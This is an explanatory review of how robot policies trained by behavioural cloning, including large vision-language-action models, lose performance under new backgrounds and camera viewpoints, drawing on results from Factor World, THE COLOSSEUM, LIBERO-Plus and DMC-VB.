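# Why policies cloned from recorded images fail when the background or the camera changes

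## What is behavioural cloning from images, and which visual changes should not matter?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded actions. Someone performs a task many times, often by steering a robot by remote control, while cameras film the scene and a computer logs the commands. A neural network then learns to output the command that went with each recorded image. The network does not need to practise on the robot, and most large robot models now learn mainly this way.

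Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) note in *DMC-VB* that agents trained on recorded images can fail after minor changes to the background or the camera viewpoint, although neither affects the task. The problem persists in larger models. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review evidence that some robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

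### Learning from a fixed recording

A policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. Here the observation is one or more camera images, sometimes with readings from the robot's joints, and the action might be a small movement of the gripper together with a command to open or close it. A demonstration is one recorded run of the task, a sequence of observations and the actions taken at each. Behavioural cloning pools the pairs of observation o and action a from all the demonstrations and adjusts the policy π to make this quantity small:

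L(π) = average over recorded pairs (o, a) of ‖π(o) − a‖²

The loss sums the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action over the recorded pairs, as in Ortiz and colleagues. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm to the right and 1 cm down, and the policy predicts 1 cm to the right and 1 cm down, the pair adds 1² + 0² = 1 to the sum. The loss has no term for whether the robot picked anything up. It is also computed only on recorded images, so the policy can output any action for an image unlike those without raising the loss.

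Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed recording, but the recording includes rewards, which are numbers that score how well the task is going. Training favours actions that earn more reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the method as learning without interacting with the environment during training. TD3-BC, a simple algorithm of this kind, adds a reward estimate to the cloning objective. Its policy maximizes λQ(o, π(o)) − ‖π(o) − a‖², where Q is a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, and λ sets the weight of that estimate, so that only the cloning loss remains when λ is zero.

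Whether the rewards help depends on the data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* that when the data come from a perfect expert and nothing is known about the structure of the environment, no offline method can do appreciably better than cloning in the worst case. All of the error then comes from states that do not appear in the recording. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning on long tasks with noisy demonstrations, or where only a few moments require exactly the expert's action. The result for perfect experts is relevant to changed backgrounds because a familiar scene in front of a repainted wall produces an image that is not in the recording. Recorded rewards do not help with such images unless the network generalizes across walls.

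In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own training data by acting, and each updated policy collects more. Some versions also reuse old experience stored in a buffer, but they are still online because they keep collecting new data. Collecting data this way takes time and, on real machines, can be dangerous and break equipment. Training a policy only on recordings is offline, however the recordings were made. Ortiz and colleagues, for example, recorded demonstrations from agents that had learned online, but the policies they cloned from those recordings count as trained offline.

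A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes a written instruction as well as images. Its builders usually fine-tune a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write the general form as π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the robot's joint readings and A for a short run of future actions, which the model predicts together. Most VLAs keep no memory of earlier inputs. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each training trajectory contains visual observations, a sequence of actions and an instruction stating the goal. The learning problem is therefore the one described above, with an instruction added to the input.

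Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, call behavioural cloning the dominant paradigm for VLAs, and the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that most VLAs learn by supervised training on images, language and actions. The training target is always the recorded action, but the loss is often something other than squared error. Some VLAs divide each movement into bins and predict the right bin as a language model predicts the next word. Others minimize the absolute error, or use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. Diffusion and flow matching have an advantage when demonstrators disagreed. If half of them went left around an obstacle and half went right, minimizing squared error gives the average, which runs straight into the obstacle, while a diffusion model can represent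 both routes.

Reinforcement learning is usually applied to a VLA after it has been trained by cloning. The most developed case that Kadam and Parsa describe is RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together. On the hardest of its tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Kadam and Parsa still give supervised fine-tuning as the default for adapting a VLA to a new robot.

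### What makes a wall irrelevant

Saying that a wall's colour should not matter is a claim about the task, which Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) made precise in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choices, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance. In their version, the exogenous block Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation, such as an image, instead of the state itself, and the state has two parts. The endogenous part, s, contains what the agent can influence, and the exogenous part, ξ (xi), contains everything else. In their example of a walk through a park, the walker's position is endogenous, while the ducks, the swaying trees and the changing light are exogenous.

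The two parts must start independently of each other and evolve separately:

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

Here s′ and ξ′ are the values one step later. The action a appears only in the first factor, and s and ξ do not influence each other. Under a further condition, the block assumption, two different states can never produce the same observation. One function can therefore recover s from the image, and another can recover ξ.

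Ortiz and colleagues add that the exogenous part cannot affect the reward, so the best action depends on s alone. At the last step of the task, the agent only has to maximize a reward that depends on s and a, so ξ does not affect the choice. One step earlier, the agent must also consider the value of the next s, which again depends only on s and a. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses the term "endogenous policy" for a policy that is not a function of the exogenous noise, and notes that this complete separation is stricter than an earlier definition by Dietterich and colleagues.

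Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup in front of a wall. The endogenous part of the state contains the arm's joint angles and speeds, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cup. The exogenous part contains the colour of the wall, a poster on it and the daylight that falls on it. The arm's movements and the wall's appearance do not affect each other. The reward is 1 if the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise, whatever the wall looks like. With 100 arrangements of arm and cup and 50 appearances of the wall, there are 5,000 states, but the best action depends only on the arrangement of arm and cup. The wall's colour is a control-irrelevant factor because it changes the image but not the task state, the reward or the best action. Such a factor is called a visual distractor when an experimenter varies it on purpose.

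Small changes to the scene can break the conditions. If the arm casts a shadow on the wall, the shadow moves with the arm and is no longer exogenous. A white cup in front of a white wall may be invisible, in which case the image does not show where it is and the block assumption fails. A robot that misses that cup lacks information, which is a different fault from depending on the wall. Even in a plain scene, a single image does not show how fast the arm is moving, so Ortiz and colleagues give their policies three consecutive frames. They class the camera's viewpoint as exogenous along with the background, but the camera is a harder case because moving it shifts where the cup appears in the image.

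*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction that is easier to apply to a real robot. A change is visual if it alters the distribution of initial images, and behavioural if an expert would act differently because of it. A new tablecloth is only a visual change, but a higher table is also a behavioural one because the hand must stop sooner. A policy that fails with the higher table has failed to adapt to a change that matters. The taxonomy lists scene appearance and camera viewpoint as separate purely visual changes.

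### Three different tests

In the exogenous block setting, then, some policy that does not depend on the wall performs as well as any that does. The cloning loss does not ensure that training will find such a policy. How likely training is to find one depends on how the wall varied in the demonstrations, which differs between experiments that are all described as testing robustness to backgrounds.

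Suppose every demonstration took place in front of a white wall, and the test uses a green one. A policy that does not depend on the wall and one that works only in front of a white wall can have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer either. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that benchmarks with a single training setting and many test settings include only visual changes because the problem is so hard. It says there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning methods to behave correctly on values entirely outside those seen in training. Success in such a test has to come from something other than the demonstrations, such as earlier training on other images.

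If the demonstrations were recorded in front of walls of forty different colours and the policy fails in front of a forty-first from the same range, the recordings contained evidence that wall colour is irrelevant, but training did not make full use of it. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, defines "unseen data shift" to require that training include more than one value of the attribute, because only then can a model learn to be invariant to it. Ortiz and colleagues test in this way, with new distractors drawn from the training distribution. If the test wall has a mural instead, the case is closer to one where the wall never varied in training, because a mural is outside the range of plain colours.

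The wall may also have varied together with the action. For example, the demonstrators might have recorded cups on the left of the table in front of a white wall on Monday, and cups on the right in front of a green wall on Tuesday. Both colours are then familiar, and each perfectly predicts the direction of the reach. A test with a cup on the left in front of the green wall breaks this link. Although each recording obeys the exogenous model, the collection as a whole does not, because the cup's starting position is not independent of the wall.

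Wiles and colleagues call this situation spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example, a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so that colour predicts the label as well as shape does. A policy that reaches right whenever the wall is green has learned a shortcut, meaning that it depends on a control-irrelevant factor that happened to predict the action in the training data. It would fail in a recognizable way, by moving the hand firmly to the side where there is no cup. A policy trained only with white walls, by contrast, might do anything in front of a green one.

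### Measuring the loss

The generalization gap is the success rate under training conditions minus the success rate under changed conditions. If a policy lifts the cup in 90 of 100 attempts in front of the white wall and in 55 of 100 in front of the green one, the gap is 35 percentage points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the gap using average total reward instead of success rate. It recommends reporting the score under changed conditions first and the gap as a supplement, because a policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A policy that succeeds 60 times in 100 with the white wall and 50 times with the green one has a gap of only 10 points, but it lifts the cup less often in both settings than the policy with the 35-point gap.

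The representation gap is the score of a policy trained on the true state minus the score of a policy trained on images. The true state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and positions. Both policies learn from the same demonstrations and are tested under the same conditions. If the state policy scores 950 and the image policy scores 700, the gap is 250. Ortiz and colleagues treat the state policy's score as an upper bound on what better image processing could achieve, because the state doesn't include background details such as the wall.

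An image policy can have no generalization gap and still have a large representation gap. For example, if it earns 700 points both in front of the walls it trained on and in front of new ones, and the state policy earns 950, the generalization gap is zero and the representation gap is 250. Part of the representation gap may have nothing to do with the walls, because the state includes speeds and hidden positions that are hard to read from images. Comparing the representation gap with and without distractors helps separate this cause from the effect of the walls.

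## How much performance is lost when a policy meets a background or camera it never saw vary?

In a zero-shot test, a policy trained with one wall or camera position is tested with a new one without further training. In 2021 Xing, Gupta and colleagues ran such a test in *KitchenShift*, a simulated kitchen where policies learned a multi-stage task from images. The methods they tried were not robust to new lighting, a new camera view, or changes in the kitchen itself, such as an object facing another way. KitchenShift had only three tasks and fewer than ten values for each factor it varied. Later tests were larger and gave separate figures for walls and cameras.

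### A real robot with new walls, tables and camera angles

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that picks up a named object, such as a drink can, from a cabinet top. Its policy used RT-1, a network that takes the last six images and a written instruction as input and outputs each component of the movement as one of 256 bins. The training set held more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded at three locations and on three tables. The robot's base started from a different place each time, but its head, which carries the cameras, always had the same orientation.

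In the familiar setting, the robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials. When the researchers covered the wall behind the workspace with patterned paper, it succeeded in 88.9%. Putting the same paper on the cabinet top lowered the success rate to 52.8%, and turning the robot's head to a new angle lowered it to 45.8%. New lighting and unfamiliar objects on the table had smaller effects, lowering it to 83.3% and 80.6%.

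The researchers tested three walls, three tables and two angles, with 12 trials for each. The percentages match 32 successes in 36 trials for walls, 19 in 36 for tables and 11 in 24 for angles. One more or one fewer failure in 12 trials changes a success rate by 8.3 points, so the 2.8-point loss with new walls can't be distinguished from no loss. The losses with new tables and new angles are much too large to be explained that way.

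The policy had an advantage with new walls, however, because its demonstrations came from several places and showed a variety of backgrounds. Only the camera result tests a change in something that stayed fixed in training, the head angle. The table result is harder to explain by familiarity, since the recordings included three tables. A new texture seems to do more harm under the objects than behind them.

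Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a simulator with 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors. They studied three of the tasks, which were moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door. A scripted expert supplied 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations per task, spread over 5, 20, 50 or 100 training environments. Each environment had its own combination of background (here, the floor texture), camera position, lighting and other factors. The researchers then tested 100 new values of one factor while keeping the others unchanged.

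With five training environments, the largest generalization gap was about 40 percentage points. With 100, every gap was below 10 points. New camera positions were harder than new backgrounds, as on the real robot. New backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractor objects, whereas on the real robot they were easier. Xie and colleagues suggest that the variety of backgrounds in the real recordings explains the difference. Even the policies trained with the least variety had seen five floor textures and five camera positions, so the gap is probably larger for a policy that has seen only one of each.

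In this comparison, the camera stayed within 2.5 cm of its usual position along each axis, a small distance relative to the 70 by 40 cm table, and it rotated only slightly. When the researchers widened this range to 5 and then 7.5 cm in both training and testing, the gap roughly doubled.

### Small camera shifts that did little harm

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, got a different result for cameras. They applied 14 kinds of change to 20 tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task without any of the changes, then tested them on 25 episodes of each task under each change. According to the paper's summary, success fell by 30–50% across the kinds of change, and by more than 75% when several occurred together.

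Those figures are a poor guide to the effect of changing walls or cameras. Two of the policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, passed ordinary colour images through encoders pretrained on other data. Averaging the paper's task-by-task results gives each a success rate of about 3% before anything changed. Pumacay and colleagues name camera position among the factors that hurt these policies most, but both policies already failed almost every time. Over 500 episodes, moving the cameras reduced successes by about ten for R3M-MLP and about four for MVP-MLP.

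The other two policies, PerAct and RVT, also received depth images, which record how far each point is from the camera. They could do many of the tasks, and their success rates changed little when the walls looked different or the cameras moved. PerAct succeeded in 34.5% of episodes in the original scenes, 33.5% with new wall textures and 36.3% with moved cameras. RVT's average success rates in the same conditions were 43.6%, 46.4% and 42.2%. Changing the table's appearance lowered success more. PerAct fell to 23.2% with new table textures, and RVT fell to 30.0% with new table colours.

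Results for single tasks varied much more. With moved cameras, RVT's success at moving a clothes hanger fell from 80% to zero, while its success at straightening a rope rose from 32% to 68%. Each figure comes from 25 episodes and one training run, so some of these changes are probably noise. The averages over 20 tasks are more reliable, and they show no clear loss from moving the camera.

The camera shifts were small here too. Each position coordinate changed by at most 0.1 and each angle by at most 0.05, which would be 10 cm and about 3° if the simulator used its usual metres and radians. Unlike most cloned policies, the two policies also use depth readings to rebuild the scene in three dimensions instead of learning directly from the captured view. Pumacay and colleagues say this makes them robust to camera changes.

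In a smaller experiment, Pumacay and colleagues repeated four of the tasks on a real arm, training PerAct on five demonstrations of each. They checked how well success in simulation predicted success on the arm using R², a measure of fit that is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line. R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for a group of factors that included wall texture, but only between 0.46 and 0.52 for a group that included camera position. For this policy, simulation is therefore a weaker guide to the effect of moving a real robot's camera than to the effect of changing wall texture. The team also recalibrated the real camera at each new position, which would not happen if the camera were knocked by accident.

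### Ten larger models on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on ten VLAs. It started from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation on which several of the models succeeded more than 95% of the time. It then varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise.

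A background change either gave the whole scene a new texture from a collection of 950, for example turning a painted wall into brick, or replaced the texture of a surface such as the tabletop or floor. The category therefore combines walls with tables, which Xie and colleagues had found to differ greatly. A camera change affected only the external camera that watches the scene, even if the robot also had a wrist camera.

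Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and later removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030. Their main table gives the models' scores on the original tasks and on the altered tasks before filtering. Their appendix gives averages for the filtered set, which differ from those in the main table, in some cases by more than nine points. The figures below come from the main table, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

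| Model | Original LIBERO | New camera viewpoint | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% (−75.4) | 25.3% (−51.2) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% (−37.4) | 92.4% (−4.7) |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% (−78.4) | 78.5% (−15.7) |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% (−90.9) | 80.0% (−15.2) |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% (−78.8) | 14.5% (−64.6) |

OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters, divides movements into bins. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, outputs continuous movements and adds a wrist camera. π0 generates actions by flow matching. UniVLA first predicts a compressed code for the action, and WorldVLA also learns to predict the next image.

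All ten models lost more to the camera than to the background. The average loss was 62 points for the camera, the largest of the seven types of change, and 23 points for the background, the smallest. Six models lost more than 75 points when the camera moved. π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that encodes its actions differently, had the smallest camera loss, at 19.1 points.

Losses from new backgrounds varied much more from model to model. OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 5 points, and a version of it without the wrist camera lost less than 3. WorldVLA lost more than four-fifths of its successes and OpenVLA about two-thirds. Results from WorldVLA or OpenVLA-OFT alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much new backgrounds hurt VLAs in general.

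These models had seen more than one background in training. OpenVLA, for instance, had learned from more than 970,000 recordings from many kinds of robot before being fine-tuned on LIBERO, but its success rate still fell to 1.1% when the camera moved.

### Changing the wall and the camera together

A robot in a new room is likely to meet a new background and a new camera position at once. Xie and colleagues found that such combinations are often no worse than their harder part. They compared the success rate under two changes, P(A+B), with the lower of the two success rates under one change:

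relative difference = (P(A+B) − min(P(A), P(B))) / min(P(A), P(B))

If a policy succeeds 60% of the time with a new wall, 40% with a new camera position and 38% with both, success with both differs from success with the harder change alone by (38 − 40)/40, or −5%. In Factor World, this relative difference was between −6% and 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs of factors. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture alone and 55.6% with both a new table texture and a new wall. No real-robot test combined a new wall with a new camera angle.

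LIBERO-Plus tests new backgrounds and camera viewpoints together in simulation, and there the two changes do compound. In a separate experiment with 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 85.75% of the time with new backgrounds, 57.3% with new camera viewpoints and 37.7% with both. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the relative difference between both changes and new viewpoints alone is −34%. If the two changes had acted independently, about half of the trials would have succeeded. Fei and colleagues tested 15 pairs of changes for interaction, and background and camera deviated most from independence.

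The two studies may disagree because they trained and tested their policies differently. Factor World trained its policies on several values of every factor, then tested them on new values, and its cameras moved by only a few centimetres. LIBERO-Plus tested policies that had been fine-tuned on recordings without such variation, and it shifted the camera much further. The finding that most pairs of factors do not compound may therefore hold only for policies trained on variation in each factor.

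### Results from 2026

Newer models lose little performance when the background changes, but most still lose a lot when the camera moves. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0, a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B, on standard LIBERO and then tested it on the 10,030 filtered LIBERO-Plus tasks without further training. It succeeded in 96.75% of trials on standard LIBERO, 94.05% with new backgrounds and 65.67% with new camera viewpoints.

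The loss from changing the background may be even smaller than 2.7 points, because Fei and colleagues removed the tasks that most of their baseline models solved, leaving tasks that are harder than a random selection of background changes. This filtering may also have inflated the 31-point loss from changing the camera, but it is unlikely to account for much of a loss that large.

*ΔWAM* (2026) gives LIBERO-Plus scores for a number of other recent models. They appear below with the result from Ma and colleagues.

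| Model | Original LIBERO | New camera viewpoint | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 94.6% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 23.4% | 96.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 64.2% | 93.4% |
| HoloBrain0-GD | 96.7% | 65.5% | 90.3% |
| ABot-M0, as first released | 98.6% | 60.4% | 91.6% |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B (Ma and colleagues) | 96.75% | 65.67% | 94.05% |

These six models lose between 2 and 7 points with new backgrounds and between 21 and 75 with new camera viewpoints. X-VLA has the best score for backgrounds and the worst for cameras, so a model that is robust to one change is not necessarily robust to the other.

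Scores for a single model can also vary widely. The original π0 scored 13.8% under camera changes on the filtered tasks, but *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun that scored 61.0%. The two runs were much closer on standard LIBERO (94.2% and 91.3%) and on new backgrounds (81.4% and 84.1%). Fei and colleagues attribute differences in robustness to a model's architecture and training method. The 47-point gap between the two π0 runs suggests that details of fine-tuning or evaluation can matter as much, and that a camera score is better evidence about a particular trained copy of a model than about its design.

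An average score over all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus can hide poor performance from new camera viewpoints. ΔWAM, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do, scored 87.8% overall, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM, an earlier model of the same type. But only 1,599 of the 10,030 tasks involve a new camera viewpoint, so a model that failed all of them and succeeded at everything else would still score 84%.

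### How minor were the changes?

Not all the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus were small, although researchers often describe the changes that break a policy that way. Xing and colleagues wrote of "minor shifts", and Fei and colleagues of "modest perturbations" that reduce success from 95% to below 30%. The LIBERO-Plus appendix describes three kinds of camera change. One moved the camera back to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance, another turned it in place by 2° to 10°, and the third moved it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°.

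If a camera is one metre from a table, turning it by 2° shifts the centre of the picture by about 3.5 cm on the table, and turning it by 10° shifts it by about 18 cm. Someone brushing against the tripod could easily cause the 2° turn. Moving the same camera 75° around the scene would put it about 1.2 m from where it started, and its images would show different sides of the objects.

The published camera scores average over all three kinds of change. Fei and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four models solved each task, not by how far the camera moved. UniVLA scored 4.3%, so it failed on almost every task with a changed camera, presumably including many where the change was small. OpenVLA-OFT's score of 59.7% is harder to interpret, because the model might cope with all the small turns and fail only on the large moves.

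Factor World provides better evidence on small shifts. A range of 2.5 cm was enough to make the camera one of the harder factors, even for policies trained on several camera positions. The main exception is THE COLOSSEUM, where shifts of perhaps 10 cm and 3° had almost no average effect on policies that use depth. There is good evidence that a small camera change can seriously harm policies that work directly from colour images, but no study here measures how the loss grows degree by degree on a large VLA.

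The claim that minor visual changes are enough to make a policy fail is weaker for backgrounds. Covering a wall with patterned paper, or changing it from paint to brick, alters a large part of the image, yet Xie and colleagues' robot and the 2026 models lost only a few points to changes of this kind. OpenVLA and WorldVLA did fail badly, but the new texture covered a whole wall or tabletop, so their results do not show that minor changes are enough.

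Changes nearer to the task can reduce performance more than a new wall does. *BOSS* (2025) tested what happens in a long task when one skill begins in a scene that an earlier skill has altered, as would happen in a robot's ordinary work. In the simplest version of the test, average performance fell by 67%, 35% and 34% for three behavioural cloning methods and by 54% for OpenVLA, even though the walls and camera had not changed.

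## Does the failure persist when the training data already contain varied backgrounds and cameras?

The failure persists on some tasks. The main evidence comes from DMC-VB, in which Ortiz and colleagues recorded simulated bodies against many backgrounds and from many camera positions, then tested cloned policies with new backgrounds and viewpoints of the same kind. The policies lost almost none of their score on an easy walking task, more than half on a running task, and most of it on a task with a walking humanoid.

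### Three bodies and three distractor settings

DMC-VB builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent learns to move a jointed body. DMC-VB has three locomotion tasks. The bodies in walker-walk and cheetah-run have two legs and move only in a vertical plane, while the humanoid-walk body has many more joints and is much harder to control.

For each task, Ortiz and colleagues trained a demonstrator online using the true state instead of images, and saved copies of it as it improved. The expert is the first copy to reach 95% of the final score, and the medium demonstrator reaches 50%. A "mixed" demonstrator combines eight copies that score between zero and 50%, and a random one picks actions at random. Each dataset contains one million steps, or 2,000 episodes for the locomotion tasks.

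The recordings come in three visual settings:

- **None:** the scene stays plain.
- **Static:** each episode has a picture as its background, a randomly placed camera that stays still, and a body of varying colour.
- **Dynamic:** the background is a video, the camera moves randomly, and the body's colour varies.

The pictures and videos are synthetic and show falling objects. As with the forty-first wall colour, the test distractors are new but come from the same range as the training distractors.

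The table gives average scores for policies cloned from expert data. A perfect episode scores about 1,000.

| Task | No distractors | Static | Dynamic | Policy given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 948 | 932 | 913 | 960 |
| Cheetah | 861 | 493 | 329 | 890 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 103 | 82 | 780 |

Dynamic distractors lower the walker's score by 4%, the cheetah's by 62% and the humanoid's by 86%. They also widen the representation gap from 12 to 47 points for the walker, from 29 to 561 for the cheetah and from 193 to 698 for the humanoid. The humanoid's gap is therefore already large in the plain scene, although Ortiz and colleagues describe the gap without distractors as minimal. Distractors account for about 500 of the humanoid's 698 points.

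These figures do not separate the effect of the background from that of the camera, because both change together, along with the body's colour. DMC-VB also has seven navigation tasks in which a four-legged "ant" crosses a maze where only the textures and colours of the floors and walls vary. However, the published maze scores are grouped by maze difficulty and demonstrator skill, with no plain maze for comparison.

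The scores are also not enough to calculate a generalization gap, because Ortiz and colleagues did not report how the policies performed with the training distractors. A humanoid policy that scores 82 may have learned to walk in front of the training videos but failed with new ones, or it may never have learned to walk in front of any video.

The way the scores were chosen probably makes the image policies look slightly better than they are, so the true representation gap may be larger than the table shows. Ortiz and colleagues tested each policy over 30 episodes every 20,000 steps of a 400,000-step training run, and reported the best of the roughly 20 results. Picking the best of many tests raises a noisy score more than a steady one, and the image policies were much noisier. For the cheetah, the standard error was 28 points for the image policy with dynamic distractors and 2 points for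 the policy given the true state.

The networks were also small, with fewer than five million parameters per cloned policy by the dimensions given in the paper, compared with about seven billion for OpenVLA. The input images measured 64 by 64 pixels. Ortiz and colleagues note that synthetic distractors may not represent real scenes well.

### Weaker demonstrators sometimes gave better policies

In the plain scene, a humanoid policy cloned from the expert outscored one cloned from the medium demonstrator, as expected, by 587 to 406. Distractors reversed the order. The policy cloned from the medium demonstrator scored 238 against 82 with dynamic distractors, and 288 against 103 with static ones. Under dynamic distractors it kept 59% of its plain-scene score, while the policy cloned from the expert kept 14%.

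The cheetah showed a weaker version of the same pattern. With dynamic distractors, it scored 417 when trained on medium data and 329 when trained on expert data, but with static distractors expert data were slightly better. The walker did best with expert data in every setting.

Ortiz and colleagues expect that the medium data help because they cover a wider range of positions. A less skilled demonstrator gets into more awkward positions, so a policy that makes a mistake is less likely to reach a position unlike any in the recording. They support this with the spread of rewards in the datasets, an indirect measure of how varied the positions are.

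That support is good for the walker, whose episode rewards have a standard deviation of 109 in the medium data and 20 in the expert data. It is weaker for the humanoid, which had the largest reversal but standard deviations of 16 in the medium data and 21 in the expert data. The lowest-scoring medium episode for the humanoid earned 10 points, presumably because it fell, whereas the lowest expert episode earned 651. The medium data therefore contain at least some failures that the expert data lack, but the rewards do not show how many.

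The medium demonstrator's gait may also be easier to copy with inaccurate information about the body. A slower or less demanding movement might tolerate errors that would cause a fall with the expert's gait. Ortiz and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately, for example by adding varied positions to the data while keeping the expert's gait.

### Rewards and pretraining did not help

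Ortiz and colleagues compared plain cloning, which trains the whole network at once, with the offline reinforcement learning method TD3-BC and several kinds of pretraining. The pretraining methods first train the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into a short list of numbers, on a different task. They then freeze its weights and train only the rest of the policy by cloning.

The encoder's first job differed between methods:

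- An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one observation to the next.
- An autoencoder compresses the image and reconstructs it.
- A latent forward model predicts the encoder's output for the next observation from its current output and the action.
- A state predictor estimates the true state, which is available only during training.

The researchers also tried DINO, an existing image encoder trained on other pictures. These are the scores on expert data with dynamic distractors:

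| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 913 | 329 | 82 |
| TD3-BC | 881 | 288 | 29 |
| Inverse dynamics, then cloning | 883 | 250 | 61 |
| State prediction, then cloning | 886 | 326 | 45 |
| Autoencoder, then cloning | 294 | 228 | 13 |
| DINO, then cloning | 33 | 120 | 9 |
| Latent forward model, then cloning | 33 | 13 | 2 |

TD3-BC's result is unsurprising, since recorded rewards add little to expert data and do not help with new backgrounds. When trained on a mix of good and mediocre demonstrations, TD3-BC had a possible advantage on the walker in the plain scene, scoring 797 to cloning's 741, but the difference is about the size of the standard error. With dynamic distractors, cloning was ahead again, by 621 to 558.

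Most of the pretraining methods used the same recordings as the later cloning, so they added no new backgrounds or viewpoints. Inverse dynamics becomes more like cloning as the two observations move further apart in time. A frame from much later gives little information about the current action, so the network must predict the action from the current image, as a cloned policy does. Ortiz and colleagues found that its scores approached those of cloning as they increased this interval.

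The poor result for DINO is weak evidence against pretrained image encoders in general. DINO takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the researchers padded the smaller images to that size with a border. The scene therefore filled only about 8% of the input, and the encoder could not adapt because its weights were frozen.

Pretraining did help when expert data were scarce. Ortiz and colleagues pretrained encoders on the full mixed-quality dataset, then cloned a policy from only 20 expert episodes. This gave better policies than cloning from the 20 episodes alone, especially with distractors. Pooling the mixed and expert data for cloning made the policies worse, since they then copied poor actions too. Large amounts of poor data can evidently help train an encoder, even when the actions in the data are not worth copying.

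### What the cloned encoders discard

To find out what information the encoders kept, Ortiz and colleagues froze each one and trained two networks on its output, one to reconstruct the original image and the other to recover the true state. If the first network can reproduce the background, the encoder must have kept information about it.

With distractors, the state could be decoded most accurately from the encoders trained by cloning and by inverse dynamics, but their image reconstructions were the worst and left out the background objects and the body's colour. The autoencoder gave the best reconstructions but less accurate states, and the policies built on it were worse. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, also found that an encoder trained by inverse dynamics dropped background videos and body colour.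 *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* reports that, across several simulated environments, policies tend to perform better when the state can be decoded more accurately from the pretrained encoder they use.

Cloned encoders discarded much of the background, yet the cheetah and humanoid policies still did badly. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the failure, that the encoder keeps the background and the policy reacts to it. The experiment doesn't rule that explanation out, because the published summary averages over tasks and demonstrators, and the humanoid's encoder may have discarded less than the walker's. An encoder could also keep a faint trace of the background that barely improves a reconstructed picture but still changes the policy's action.

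The encoder is still part of the problem. A policy trained on the same demonstrations but given the true state scored 780 on the humanoid, so the demonstrations contain enough information for a good policy, and some of the error must arise in extracting the state from the image. An encoder can filter out a busy background and still estimate a leg's position less accurately against it. Ortiz and colleagues found that the humanoid's state was harder to predict than those of the other two, and that velocities were the hardest part to predict.

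The state-prediction result in the table fits this explanation. Those encoders were trained directly to output the true state, and this training did not reward them for keeping information about the background, but the resulting policies were no better than cloned ones. Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the state that are difficult to see. Anyone who blames the encoder therefore has to account for inaccurate readings of the body as well as attention to the background, and explain why the same inaccuracy would do more harm on some tasks than others.

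### Known and unknown distractions in V-D4RL

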